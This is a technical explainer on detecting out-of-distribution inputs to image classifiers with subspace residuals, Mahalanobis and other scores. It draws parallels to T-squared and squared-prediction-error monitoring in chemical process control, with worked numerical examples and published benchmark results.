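# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by subspace residual and reconstruction error

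## What out-of-distribution detectors measure

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). The task arises because an ordinary image classifier must assign every image to one of a fixed list of classes, and it often does so with high confidence. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels a photograph of a crab as "clapping", although its training set contained nothing related to crabs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%.

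Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes (cartoon cats in place of photographed ones), from semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class that the model has no label for. If a cat-and-dog classifier receives an airplane, for example, every label it can give is wrong. Under covariate shift a correct label still exists, and a model that finds it may well be preferable to one that flags the input as out-of-distribution. The ImageNet test sets described at the end of this section contain mostly semantic shift.

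### Features, logits and softmax

A classifier network works in two stages. All its layers but the last turn the image into a vector $z$ of $N$ activations, the feature, where $N$ is typically between a few hundred and a few thousand. The last layer is linear. It turns the feature into one raw score per class, the logits:

$$\ell = W^\top z + b$$

The matrix $W$ has one column of weights for each of the $C$ classes, so each logit is the inner product of the feature with that class's column, plus a constant from the bias vector $b$. Where $N$ exceeds $C$, a feature can move in some directions without changing any logit; these directions form the null space of the classifier weights. Softmax then converts the logits to probabilities:

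$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Much of the overconfidence comes from the exponential in softmax. With ten classes, a logit that is 5 higher than nine equal others already gives its class a probability of 94%, since $e^5$ is about 148. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, so without a "none of these" class, an image of a crab is assigned some probability of being "clapping".

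### Scores and thresholds

A detector adds a score function and a threshold to the classifier. The score function maps each input to a single number. If high scores mean unusual inputs, the detector flags an input as OOD when its score exceeds the threshold. Many papers use the opposite sign, which does not change the decisions.

Designers normally set the threshold using ID data alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual choice, a threshold at which the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs, such as 95%. This fixes the false alarm rate on ID inputs at about 5%. How many out-of-distribution inputs the detector catches then depends on how well the score separates them from ID inputs.

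### The residual from a principal subspace

Subspace detectors assume that ID features lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the full $N$-dimensional space. The simplest such surface is flat, and principal component analysis (PCA) fits it. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for features $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the training images.

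First compute their mean $\mu$ and subtract it from each of them, which centres the data. Then form the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$$

and find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in feature space. The eigenvalue that belongs to each one is the variance of the training features along it. Keep the $q$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix $U_q$. Their span is the principal subspace.

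For a new feature $z$, subtract the same training mean, since the mean of the OOD features is unknown. Multiplying by $U_q^\top$ gives $q$ coordinates within the subspace, and multiplying those by $U_q$ turns them back into an $N$-dimensional vector, the reconstruction. What remains after subtracting the reconstruction is the residual, and its length is the score:

$$r(z) = (z-\mu) - U_q U_q^\top (z-\mu), \qquad S_{\text{res}}(z) = \lVert r(z) \rVert$$

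For PCA the residual score and the reconstruction error are therefore the same number. (Autoencoders replace the two multiplications with a learned encoder and decoder.)

The residual score measures how far a feature lies from the retained subspace and ignores how far it lies from the mean within that subspace. For example, in two dimensions, let the training mean be $(2, 1)$ and the one retained eigenvector be $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. Feature A, at $(7, 1)$, is $(5, 0)$ after centring. Its coordinate along $u$ is 4, its reconstruction is $(3.2, 2.4)$, and its residual $(1.8, -2.4)$ has length 3. Feature B, at $(26, 19)$, is $(24, 18)$ after centring, which is exactly $30u$. Its residual is therefore zero, the score of a perfectly familiar input, even though B is six times as far from the mean as A. Engineers who monitor industrial processes measure distance within the subspace separately, with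 Hotelling's T-squared, and call the squared length of the residual the squared prediction error.

The number of eigenvectors to keep is a judgement call. Wang and colleagues keep 1,000 when the feature has more than 1,500 dimensions and 512 otherwise, so a "low-dimensional" subspace can still span a large fraction of the space. They also move the origin to a point computed from $W$ and $b$, rather than to the mean, to absorb the bias term of the logits. They then take the leading eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are the shifted training features. This generally gives a different subspace from centring on the mean, which matters when comparing published numbers.

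### Rival scores

The oldest of the common alternatives uses the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability,

$$\text{MSP}(z) = \max_c \, p_c$$

and treat inputs with a low value as suspect. Their reasoning was that confidence may be far too high in absolute terms and still tend to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, which is all that a threshold needs.

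Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the probability with a quantity computed from the logits before normalisation. In the sign convention where familiar inputs score high, the energy score is

$$\text{Energy}(z) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c}$$

Liu and colleagues define energy as the negative of the energy score, with an optional temperature that rescales the logits. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score, so softmax confidence depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the others, not on the overall level of the logits. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gives almost the same softmax confidence to a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a picture of a house number from the SVHN dataset (0.99). The images' energy scores are 11.19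 and 7.11, respectively. The formula is still standard. *TriScore* (2026) starts from it but first subtracts from each logit its average over ID data, because some classes have larger logits whatever the image.

Other scores use features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma_w$ of the features around their own class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

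$$S_{\text{Maha}}(z) = \min_c \, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_w^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance weights each direction by the inverse of its variance, so a small step in a direction where training features hardly vary can add as much to the distance as a large step where they vary a lot. Lee and colleagues justify this distance with a model in which each class's features are Gaussian and all classes share one covariance. Under that model, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax classifier. Their full method also perturbs the input slightly and combines several layers, while Wang and colleagues apply the distance only to the final feature in their comparisons.

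The Mahalanobis distance and the residual can rank features A and B in opposite orders. Suppose there is only one class, with variance 25 along $u$ and 1 across it. Then A has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $16/25 + 9/1 = 9.64$ and B has $900/25 = 36$, so B is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance even though A has the larger residual. With many classes, the two scores also use different covariances. The PCA covariance above includes the spread between class means, so PCA tends to keep the directions that separate classes, while $\Sigma_w$ contains only the spread within classes.

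Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian model, having found that the features of each class fail a statistical test of normality. Their nearest-neighbour score (kNN) first rescales every feature to unit length, $\hat z = z / \lVert z \rVert$, and then measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training feature:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(z) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The method uses $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The rescaling removes the feature's length and keeps only its direction. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the in-distribution data, but it must store a feature for each training image, whereas PCA needs only a mean and a matrix.

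None of these scores is the probability that an input came from another distribution. Li and colleagues argue that a logit-based score measures doubt about which known class to choose, while a feature-based score measures how atypical the activations are, and that either can be low for an input that does not belong. Training a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart does not require it to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so dogs can land among the cats in feature space, where no distance or residual can detect them. They conclude that the whole approach is misspecified. Their argument establishes that no score computed from the features can prevent some errors, but how common those errors are has to be measured for each network and each kind of unfamiliar input.

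### AUROC and FPR95

Published comparisons mostly report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input. An uninformative score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as ID (false positives) when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better.

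Suppose twenty ID images have the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD images have scores of 15.5, 18.5, 24, 30 and 40. The AUROC is the share of the 100 possible ID–OOD pairs in which the OOD image has the higher score. The OOD image at 15.5 outscores 15 ID images, the one at 18.5 outscores 18, and the other three outscore all twenty, so the AUROC is 93%. For the FPR95, a threshold of 19.5 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images. Two of the five OOD images also fall below it, so the FPR95 is 40%. A detector can therefore have a very good AUROC but a mediocre FPR95.

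Both figures depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring the residual or taking the logarithm of a probability leaves them unchanged. Neither depends on how common OOD inputs are, so both can make a detector look better than it is when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that rejects 5% of ID inputs will raise 4,995 false alarms in every 100,000 inputs, against at most 100 correct ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve because it depends on these proportions.

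### Test sets for ImageNet-1K

Much of the evidence on image classifiers uses ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data. Its training set holds 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) assembled four OOD test sets for it from the existing image collections iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Wang and colleagues added OpenImage-O. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O.

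ImageNet-1K has so many classes that it is hard to find images that show none of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any ImageNet-1K class, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found that many do not meet this definition. For example, a photograph from the Places category "hayfield" shows hay, which is an ImageNet class. If a detector accepts the photograph because of the hay, it is correct, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Their set, NINCO, contains only images that they checked one by one.

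| Test set | Images | Contents | Share showing an ImageNet-1K object, by Bitterwolf and colleagues' check |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | 110 classes of plants | 2.5% |
| SUN | 10,000 | 50 nature-related classes, such as forest and iceberg | no figure |
| Places | 10,000 | 50 categories of scene | 59.5% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 47 kinds of pattern, such as striped | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Varied Flickr photographs, chosen image by image | 4.9% |
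| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | Images from other ImageNet classes that fool a classifier | 20.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 64 classes, mostly species, with some foods, scenes and objects | excluded by hand |

Some studies use a reduced version of Textures. Wang and colleagues removed four patterns that coincide with ImageNet classes (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled), leaving 5,160 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ImageNet objects in about 20% of the images they sampled from the reduced set.

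Results on ImageNet-O need separate treatment when comparing detection scores, because one of those scores was used to build the dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues took images from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, kept those to which a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, assigned a high maximum softmax probability, and then selected clear ones by hand. That score, and to some extent any score computed from logits, is therefore at a disadvantage on this dataset, and the margin by which a feature-based score beats it overstates the feature-based score's advantage.

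Recent work often follows the OpenOOD benchmark suite in grouping out-of-distribution datasets as "near" or "far". *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as "far" from ImageNet-1K under this grouping, and NINCO and SSB-Hard as "near". SSB-Hard is a selection of semantically similar classes from the larger ImageNet-21K. For ImageNet, the labels reflect how difficult detection has been in practice more than any strict measure of semantic similarity.

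## Distance from a subspace and distance within it

A feature can be unusual because it lies off the principal subspace, or because it lies within the subspace but far from the mean. Engineers in chemical plants were separating these two cases decades before anyone applied PCA to neural network features. As MacGregor and Kourti (1995) explain in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, a plant's computers may record hundreds of variables, such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates, but only a few underlying events drive the process at any time. The readings are therefore strongly correlated, and they stay close to a low-dimensional subspace while the plant runs normally. Statistical process monitoring fits a model to readings from normal operation and raises an alarm when new readings do not fit it.

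MacGregor and Kourti illustrate the problem with two measures of product quality whose correlation is −0.94, so one is normally low when the other is high. A customer complains about one lot. Both of its measurements are within their 99% limits, so the lot looks normal on separate charts. On a plot of one variable against the other, however, it lies clearly outside the ellipse that contains the normal lots, because its two values do not fit the correlation.

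### T-squared and squared prediction error

Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix and $\lambda_i$ the variance along it. The coordinate of a new point along that direction is $t_i = u_i^\top (z-\mu)$. With $q$ of the $N$ directions kept, the two monitoring statistics are

$$T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad \text{SPE} = \lVert r(z) \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=q+1}^{N} t_i^2$$

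Hotelling's T-squared sums the squares of the retained coordinates after dividing each square by that coordinate's variance, while the squared prediction error (SPE, or Q) sums the squares of the discarded coordinates without scaling them. Plant engineers usually divide every variable by its standard deviation before fitting the model, because otherwise the principal subspace would depend on whether the plant records pressure in pascals or bars.

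Suppose there are three directions with variances 100, 25 and 0.25, and the model keeps the first two. The table gives both statistics for three points, along with the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the sum of the squared coordinates, each divided by its variance.

| Point | T-squared | SPE | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 16 |
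| (60, 0, 0) | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The point (20, 0, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean, which is unremarkable. The point (0, 0, 2) is a tenth as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is four standard deviations out in a direction where normal data hardly vary. The point (60, 0, 0) is six standard deviations out and should raise an alarm, but its SPE is zero. A detector that uses only the residual will accept it, and would also accept (6000, 0, 0).

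### Control limits

Each statistic needs a threshold, which engineers call a control limit. For T-squared, the usual limit comes from the F distribution:

$$T^2_\alpha = \frac{q(n-1)(n+1)}{n(n-q)}\, F_\alpha(q,\, n-q)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training samples and $F_\alpha(q, n-q)$ is the value that a variable with this F distribution exceeds with probability $\alpha$. MacGregor and Kourti give this formula for the case with no discarded directions, and *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process* (Rato and Reis, 2013) gives the same expression for the first $q$ principal components. The formula assumes that the data are multivariate normal, that successive samples are independent, and that the new sample was not used to estimate the mean and covariance. The limit allows for error in those estimates. In the example with $q = 2$ and a false alarm rate of 1%, the limit is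 13.3 with 20 training samples and 9.85 with 100. It approaches the corresponding chi-squared value, 9.21, as the number of samples grows.

The SPE is harder to deal with because it adds up squared normal variables with different variances, and its distribution has no simple formula. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) supplied the standard approximation in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*. It uses three sums over the discarded eigenvalues and an exponent computed from them:

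$$\theta_k = \sum_{i=q+1}^{N} \lambda_i^k \quad (k = 1, 2, 3), \qquad h_0 = 1 - \frac{2\theta_1\theta_3}{3\theta_2^2}$$

$$m_0 = 1 + \frac{h_0(h_0-1)\,\theta_2}{\theta_1^2}, \qquad s_0 = \frac{h_0\sqrt{2\theta_2}}{\theta_1}, \qquad \text{SPE}_\alpha = \theta_1\,(m_0 + z_\alpha s_0)^{1/h_0}$$

The sum $\theta_1$ is the average SPE under normal operation, and $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal value for the chosen false alarm rate (2.33 for 1%). The approximation treats the SPE, divided by its average and raised to the power $h_0$, as normally distributed with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $|s_0|$. The same limit appears as a single expression in Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), *Standardized Q-statistic for improved sensitivity in the monitoring of residuals in MSPC*, and in *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022).

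The example has one discarded direction, with variance 0.25. This gives $h_0 = 1/3$ and a 1% limit of 1.65, close to the exact value of 1.66. With 100 training samples, (20, 0, 0) passes both tests, (0, 0, 2) fails on SPE, and (60, 0, 0) fails on T-squared.

Jackson and Mudholkar assume that the covariance matrix is known, so their limit, unlike the F-based one, does not account for a small training set. PCA fits the subspace to the training samples, so their residuals are smaller than those of new samples from the same process. Westerhuis and colleagues report that industrial users had to set a nominal limit of 99.9% to avoid too many false alarms. To correct this, they use a method from earlier work that leaves out each training batch in turn, fits the model to the others and computes the residual of the batch left out. A 99% limit is sufficient for residuals computed this way.

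Recent systems often use observed percentiles instead. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) fits the model on one part of the normal data and takes both limits from another part, much as an OOD detector takes its threshold from held-out ID inputs. *OperAItor* (2026), a system of AI agents for running chemical processes when faults occur, computes both a theoretical limit and an observed percentile for each statistic and uses the larger. Its T-squared threshold is 67.9, well above the theoretical 99% limit of 42.1, so more than 1% of its 3,040 samples from simulated normal operation must have exceeded the theoretical limit. Its SPE threshold is 5.07, much closer to the theoretical limit of 4.78.

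### Faults that each statistic detects

The SPE is sensitive to broken correlations. If a temperature sensor sticks, for example, its reading may still be within the normal range but no longer agree with the pressures and flows around it. T-squared responds to extreme but consistent operation, such as a plant running far above its usual throughput with every reading raised in proportion. Wang and Jiang (2004) point out in *Fault Reconstruction Approach in Principal Component Subspace* that some process and sensor faults do not violate the PCA model, and that only T-squared can detect these.

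SPE can detect many more single-sensor faults than T-squared. In *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, Alcala and Qin (2008) generated readings for six sensors from three underlying variables plus a little noise. They then simulated 2,000 faults, each time adding an error of random size to one randomly chosen sensor. SPE detected 78.4% of the faults and T-squared detected 25.7%. A gap like this is roughly what one would expect, because an error in a single sensor almost always breaks its correlation with the other five.

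Faults in the process itself are less one-sided. The standard test is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulator that the Eastman Chemical Company based on a real plant with a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper. Rato and Reis used 52 of its variables and its 21 programmed faults. They fitted a PCA model with 17 components to fault-free data, then adjusted each limit by trial and error until it gave 1% false alarms on a second fault-free run. The adjustment matters because theoretical limits can give different statistics very different false alarm rates, and the statistics' detection rates would then not be comparable. Each test run lasts 48 hours, with a sample every three minutes, and the fault begins after eight hours. The detection rate is the share of samples taken during the fault that exceed the limit.

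| Fault | T-squared | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| 4: step change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water | 21.8% | 98.0% |
| 6: loss of the feed of reactant A | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10: random variation in the temperature of the C feed | 36.7% | 15.4% |
| 11: random variation in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water | 41.4% | 63.8% |
| 3: step change in the temperature of the D feed | 3.6% | 0.6% |
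| Mean of all 21 faults | 56.6% | 60.3% |

Fault 4 is close to a pure case of broken correlation. Chiang and Braatz (2003), in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, note that it clearly affects the flow of cooling water to the reactor. The control system probably changes this flow to hold the reactor at its normal temperature, so the flow no longer matches the other readings, most of which stay normal. Fault 6 both breaks correlations and produces extreme values. The flow of reactant A drops to zero while the controller opens its valve fully, a combination that never occurs in normal operation, and the reactor pressure climbs to its safety limit. T-squared is the better of the two statistics at detecting fault 10, though neither detects it well.

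T-squared and SPE each have the higher detection rate on ten of the 21 faults, and they tie on one. Rato and Reis found no significant difference between them on average. Some faults are missed for reasons unrelated to the choice of statistic. Readings in a plant depend on earlier readings, which ordinary PCA ignores, and a control loop can bring the variables back to normal values while the fault persists. Rato and Reis therefore built a model that predicts each sample from previous ones, and monitored the prediction errors. This method detects fault 5, a step change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, in 99.9% of samples, compared with 25.7% for T-squared and 21.7% for SPE, but fault 3 remains undetectable.

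### One index in place of two

Most plants run both charts and raise an alarm if either statistic exceeds its limit. Two tests at 1% each give a joint false alarm rate of about 2%, and an operator has two charts to watch. Yue and Qin (2001), in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, merge the statistics into one. Alcala and Qin give the formula as

$$\varphi = \frac{\text{SPE}}{\delta^2} + \frac{T^2}{\tau^2}$$

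where $\delta^2$ and $\tau^2$ are the control limits of SPE and T-squared. To set a limit for $\varphi$ itself, they find the scaled chi-squared distribution that has the same mean and variance as $\varphi$ under normal operation, and take its upper percentile.

In the three-direction example, their method gives $\delta^2 = 1.66$ and $\tau^2 = 9.21$ at the 1% level, and a limit for $\varphi$ of about 1.41. The point (20, 0, 0) scores 0.43 and passes, while (0, 0, 2) scores 2.41 and (60, 0, 0) scores 3.91, so both are flagged. A point at 80% of both the SPE and T-squared limits would score 1.6 and raise an alarm that neither chart would raise alone. But the combined index misses a point whose SPE is 20% over its limit and whose T-squared is zero, because that point scores only 1.2. In Alcala and Qin's simulation, the combined index detected slightly fewer of the sensor faults than SPE alone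 (76.5% against 78.4%).

### The Mahalanobis distance as a sum

The full squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, $D^2$, also combines the two kinds of deviation. Splitting its sum at the $q$-th direction gives

$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i} = T^2 + \sum_{i=q+1}^{N} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The last term is the residual again, but with each squared coordinate divided by its variance. (This is the distance from a single overall mean, not from class means as in Lee and colleagues' version.)

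The full distance already covers both cases, but MacGregor and Kourti argue for discarding the variances of the residual directions because the last components generally represent random noise. Dividing by their tiny variances turns slight deviations that barely affect the readings into alarms. When the variables are highly correlated, some variances may be so close to zero that the covariance matrix has no usable inverse. Estimation error makes these problems worse. If the true variance of the third direction is 0.25 but is estimated at 0.05 from a small sample, the point (0, 0, 2) has a squared distance of 80 instead of 16.

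Probabilistic PCA is a compromise between using all the small variances and using none. It models each data point as

$$z = \mu + W s + \varepsilon$$

where $s$ is a vector of $q$ independent standard normal variables, $W$ here is an $N \times q$ matrix that maps them into the data space (not the classifier's weights), and $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood leaves the $q$ largest variances as they are and replaces all the others with their average:

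$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N-q} \sum_{i=q+1}^{N} \lambda_i, \qquad D^2_{\text{PPCA}} = T^2 + \frac{\text{SPE}}{\sigma^2}$$

An average over many directions is much more stable than any single small eigenvalue. The model also gives a principled way to weight the two statistics against each other. In the example, one unit of SPE counts as much as four units of T-squared, and the combined index uses a similar ratio of about 5.6 to one.

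With only one discarded direction, probabilistic PCA and the full Mahalanobis distance are identical. They differ if the model also discards a fourth direction, with variance 0.01, so that $\sigma^2$ becomes 0.13. A residual of length 0.5 along the third direction is one standard deviation and adds 1 to the full squared distance, while a residual of the same length along the fourth is five standard deviations and adds 25. Both have an SPE of 0.25 and add 1.92 under probabilistic PCA. This equal treatment loses the best evidence available if the variance of 0.01 reflects a real constraint on normal data, but it is the safer choice if that variance is an accident of the sample.

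### Whether all residual directions should count equally

Westerhuis and colleagues raised this question for batch processes in 2000. They found that some variables have much larger residuals than others in normal operation, because the model describes them less well, and that the typical size of a residual also changes during a batch. They therefore divided each residual by its standard deviation in normal batches before squaring and summing. In a simulated polymerisation with impurities in one of the feeds, the ordinary SPE of a faulty batch was well below the 95% limit, while the standardised version exceeded it. One of the 48 normal batches also exceeded the limit, fewer than expected with a 95% limit. With only one faulty batch, the example illustrates the idea more than it tests it. Westerhuis and colleagues also suggested scaling by the full covariance of the residuals.

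Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, do this for medical images. MaRS, short for Mahalanobis Residual Scoring, takes features from a pretrained vision transformer whose weights stay fixed. A small autoencoder, trained on ID features only, compresses each 384-dimensional feature to 128 numbers and reconstructs it as $\hat z$. The detector then estimates the covariance $\Sigma_r$ of the residuals $r = z - \hat z$ on ID data and scores a new image by

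$$S_{\text{MaRS}} = r^\top \Sigma_r^{-1} r$$

The method needs no class labels. It also has no separate term for distance within the fitted surface, so a feature that the autoencoder reproduces perfectly scores zero, however extreme it is.

Di Salvo and colleagues tested it on three kinds of image. For microscope images of tumour cells, the OOD inputs came from other scanners (covariate shift), from other cancers and species (near-OOD), or from unrelated kinds of cell sample (far-OOD). For chest X-rays, the detector had to separate children from the adults in its training data. For skin lesions, it had to separate melanocytic lesions from other types. Mahalanobis++ is a class-based Mahalanobis distance on normalised features. All figures in the table are percentages.

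| Score | Cells, other scanners | Cells, near-OOD | Cells, far-OOD | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, plain residual length | 86.48 | 77.80 | 99.87 | 92.73 | 50.90 | 81.56 | 50.72 |
| kNN | 90.92 | 80.10 | 99.95 | 90.55 | 57.42 | 83.79 | 47.88 |
| PCA, plain residual length | 92.09 | 82.92 | 100.00 | 92.90 | 57.25 | 85.03 | 45.31 |
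| Mahalanobis++ | 92.56 | 83.80 | 99.99 | 93.09 | 57.24 | 85.34 | 43.59 |
| MaRS | 93.43 | 83.43 | 99.98 | 94.00 | 59.24 | 86.01 | 42.72 |

MaRS scores about 4.5 points higher in mean AUROC than the plain length of an autoencoder's residual. But the plain PCA residual is within one point of MaRS, so most of that gain only makes up for what the autoencoder lost relative to PCA. The comparison lacks a PCA residual with Mahalanobis scaling, which would be the natural test of whether the scaling helps by itself. MaRS leads Mahalanobis++ by 0.67 points, which Di Salvo and colleagues report as statistically significant. However, their test pairs three runs of MaRS on each of five datasets with the same Mahalanobis++ result repeated three times, so the fifteen comparisons are not all independent. On skin lesions, every method is close to chance.

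Di Salvo and colleagues also conclude that OOD deviations concentrate in directions where the ID residuals have low variance. For each principal direction $i$ of the ID residuals, they computed the ratio $\rho_i$ of the mean squared residual on OOD images to that on ID images. Over 90% of the ID residual variance fell in fewer than a third of the directions. The average ratio was 1.64 times larger in the remaining, low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones.

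A short calculation shows why this favours the scaling. Let $\lambda_i$ now be the ID variance of the residual along direction $i$, and assume that ID residuals average zero. The mean scores of OOD images are then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\left[\lVert r \rVert^2\right] = \sum_i \lambda_i \rho_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\left[S_{\text{MaRS}}\right] = \sum_i \rho_i$$

The plain squared length weights each ratio by the variance of its direction, so high-variance directions dominate it, whereas the Mahalanobis score weights all the ratios equally. The Mahalanobis score therefore separates the two groups' averages better when the ratios tend to be larger in low-variance directions, and worse when they tend to be larger in high-variance directions.

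"Concentrate" here means relative to the ID variance. If the low-variance directions hold 10% of the squared residual length on ID images and their ratios are uniformly 1.64 times those of the other directions, they hold only about 15% of it on OOD images. The measurement also comes from a single pair of datasets, tumour cells against breast cytology, which belongs to the far-OOD group. The plain autoencoder residual already reaches an AUROC of 99.87% on that group, so the scaling could improve almost nothing there. Its large gains came on other scanners, near-OOD cells and skin lesions, for which Di Salvo and colleagues report no ratios.

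Di Salvo and colleagues compared MaRS and Mahalanobis++ on features from two families of vision transformer at two sizes. On chest X-rays and skin lesions, MaRS did better in almost all configurations. Mahalanobis++ generally lost accuracy when the features grew from 384 to 768 dimensions, probably because its covariance became harder to estimate, while MaRS was much less affected. Using features from after the network's final normalisation layer improved Mahalanobis++ but made MaRS worse. Di Salvo and colleagues attribute the decline in MaRS to normalisation evening out the differences in variance that its score relies on.

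## Why unfamiliar inputs should leave the subspace, and when they do not

A detector works only if OOD inputs leave larger residuals than ID inputs do, regardless of how it weights the residual directions. Faults in a chemical plant often leave larger residuals because they break the normal correlations between readings. Unfamiliar images may not do so in a neural network, because they pass through the same layers as familiar ones, and those layers may impose the same correlations on their activations.

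The argument for the residual score therefore depends on three premises: ID features vary in only a few directions, OOD features have components outside those directions, and these components are longer than the residuals that ID features leave. The third is needed because ID residuals, though small compared with the features themselves, are not zero, and a threshold can catch an OOD input only if its residual is larger than theirs.

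### How few directions ID features fill

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) presented an early application of PCA to deep features. They started from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real high-dimensional data lie near surfaces of much lower dimension. They fitted a subspace at each of several layers of a network and computed two scores for each input, the likelihood of its projection under Gaussian models of the classes and its reconstruction error. Like T-squared and SPE, the two scores respectively measure how unusual an input is within the subspace and how far it lies outside.

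For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the table gives the number of independent directions that the training features occupy (the rank) and the number needed to capture 99.5% of their variance. The last two columns give the AUROC of the reconstruction error against house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of scenes (LSUN).

| Layer | Dimensions | Rank | Directions for 99.5% of variance | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, LSUN |
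|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 512 | 85 | 29 | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| Middle | 256 | 255 | 239 | 48.5% | 65.2% |
| Farthest from the output | 512 | 478 | 463 | 77.2% | 95.3% |

Near the output, 29 directions capture 99.5% of the variance in the ID features, and the residual beats softmax confidence, which reaches 93.4% on SVHN and 94.0% on LSUN. In the middle layer, capturing that much variance takes almost the whole space. This leaves little room for an OOD feature to fall outside the subspace, and the residual does no better than chance on SVHN. However, the ID features fill nearly as much of the space in the third layer, where the residual still separates LSUN well. The scores may also come from a subspace other than the 99.5% one, because Ndiour and colleagues chose the share of variance using a separate OOD dataset.

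There is a theoretical reason to expect few directions near the output. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies practically every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks from three families on seven datasets and found a common pattern, which they named neural collapse. The features of each class converge to their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, converge to equal lengths and to equal angles that are as wide as possible:

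$$\Sigma_w \to 0, \qquad \frac{(\mu_c-\mu)^\top(\mu_{c'}-\mu)}{\lVert \mu_c-\mu\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{c'}-\mu\rVert} \to -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad \text{for } c \neq c'$$

With three classes, the centred means point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and with four they point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The general arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame. Each class's weight vector also lines up with its centred mean, and the classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest mean. (Neural collapse is unrelated to "model collapse", a failure of generative models caught in self-consuming feedback loops, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains.)

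If the classes are equal in size, their centred means sum to zero, so they span only $C-1$ directions. A fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network would therefore have features in nine directions, whatever the width of its last layer, and every ID residual from that subspace would be zero. Real networks come fairly close to this. In *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept nine of 512 directions for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, to preserve around 90% of the original feature signal.

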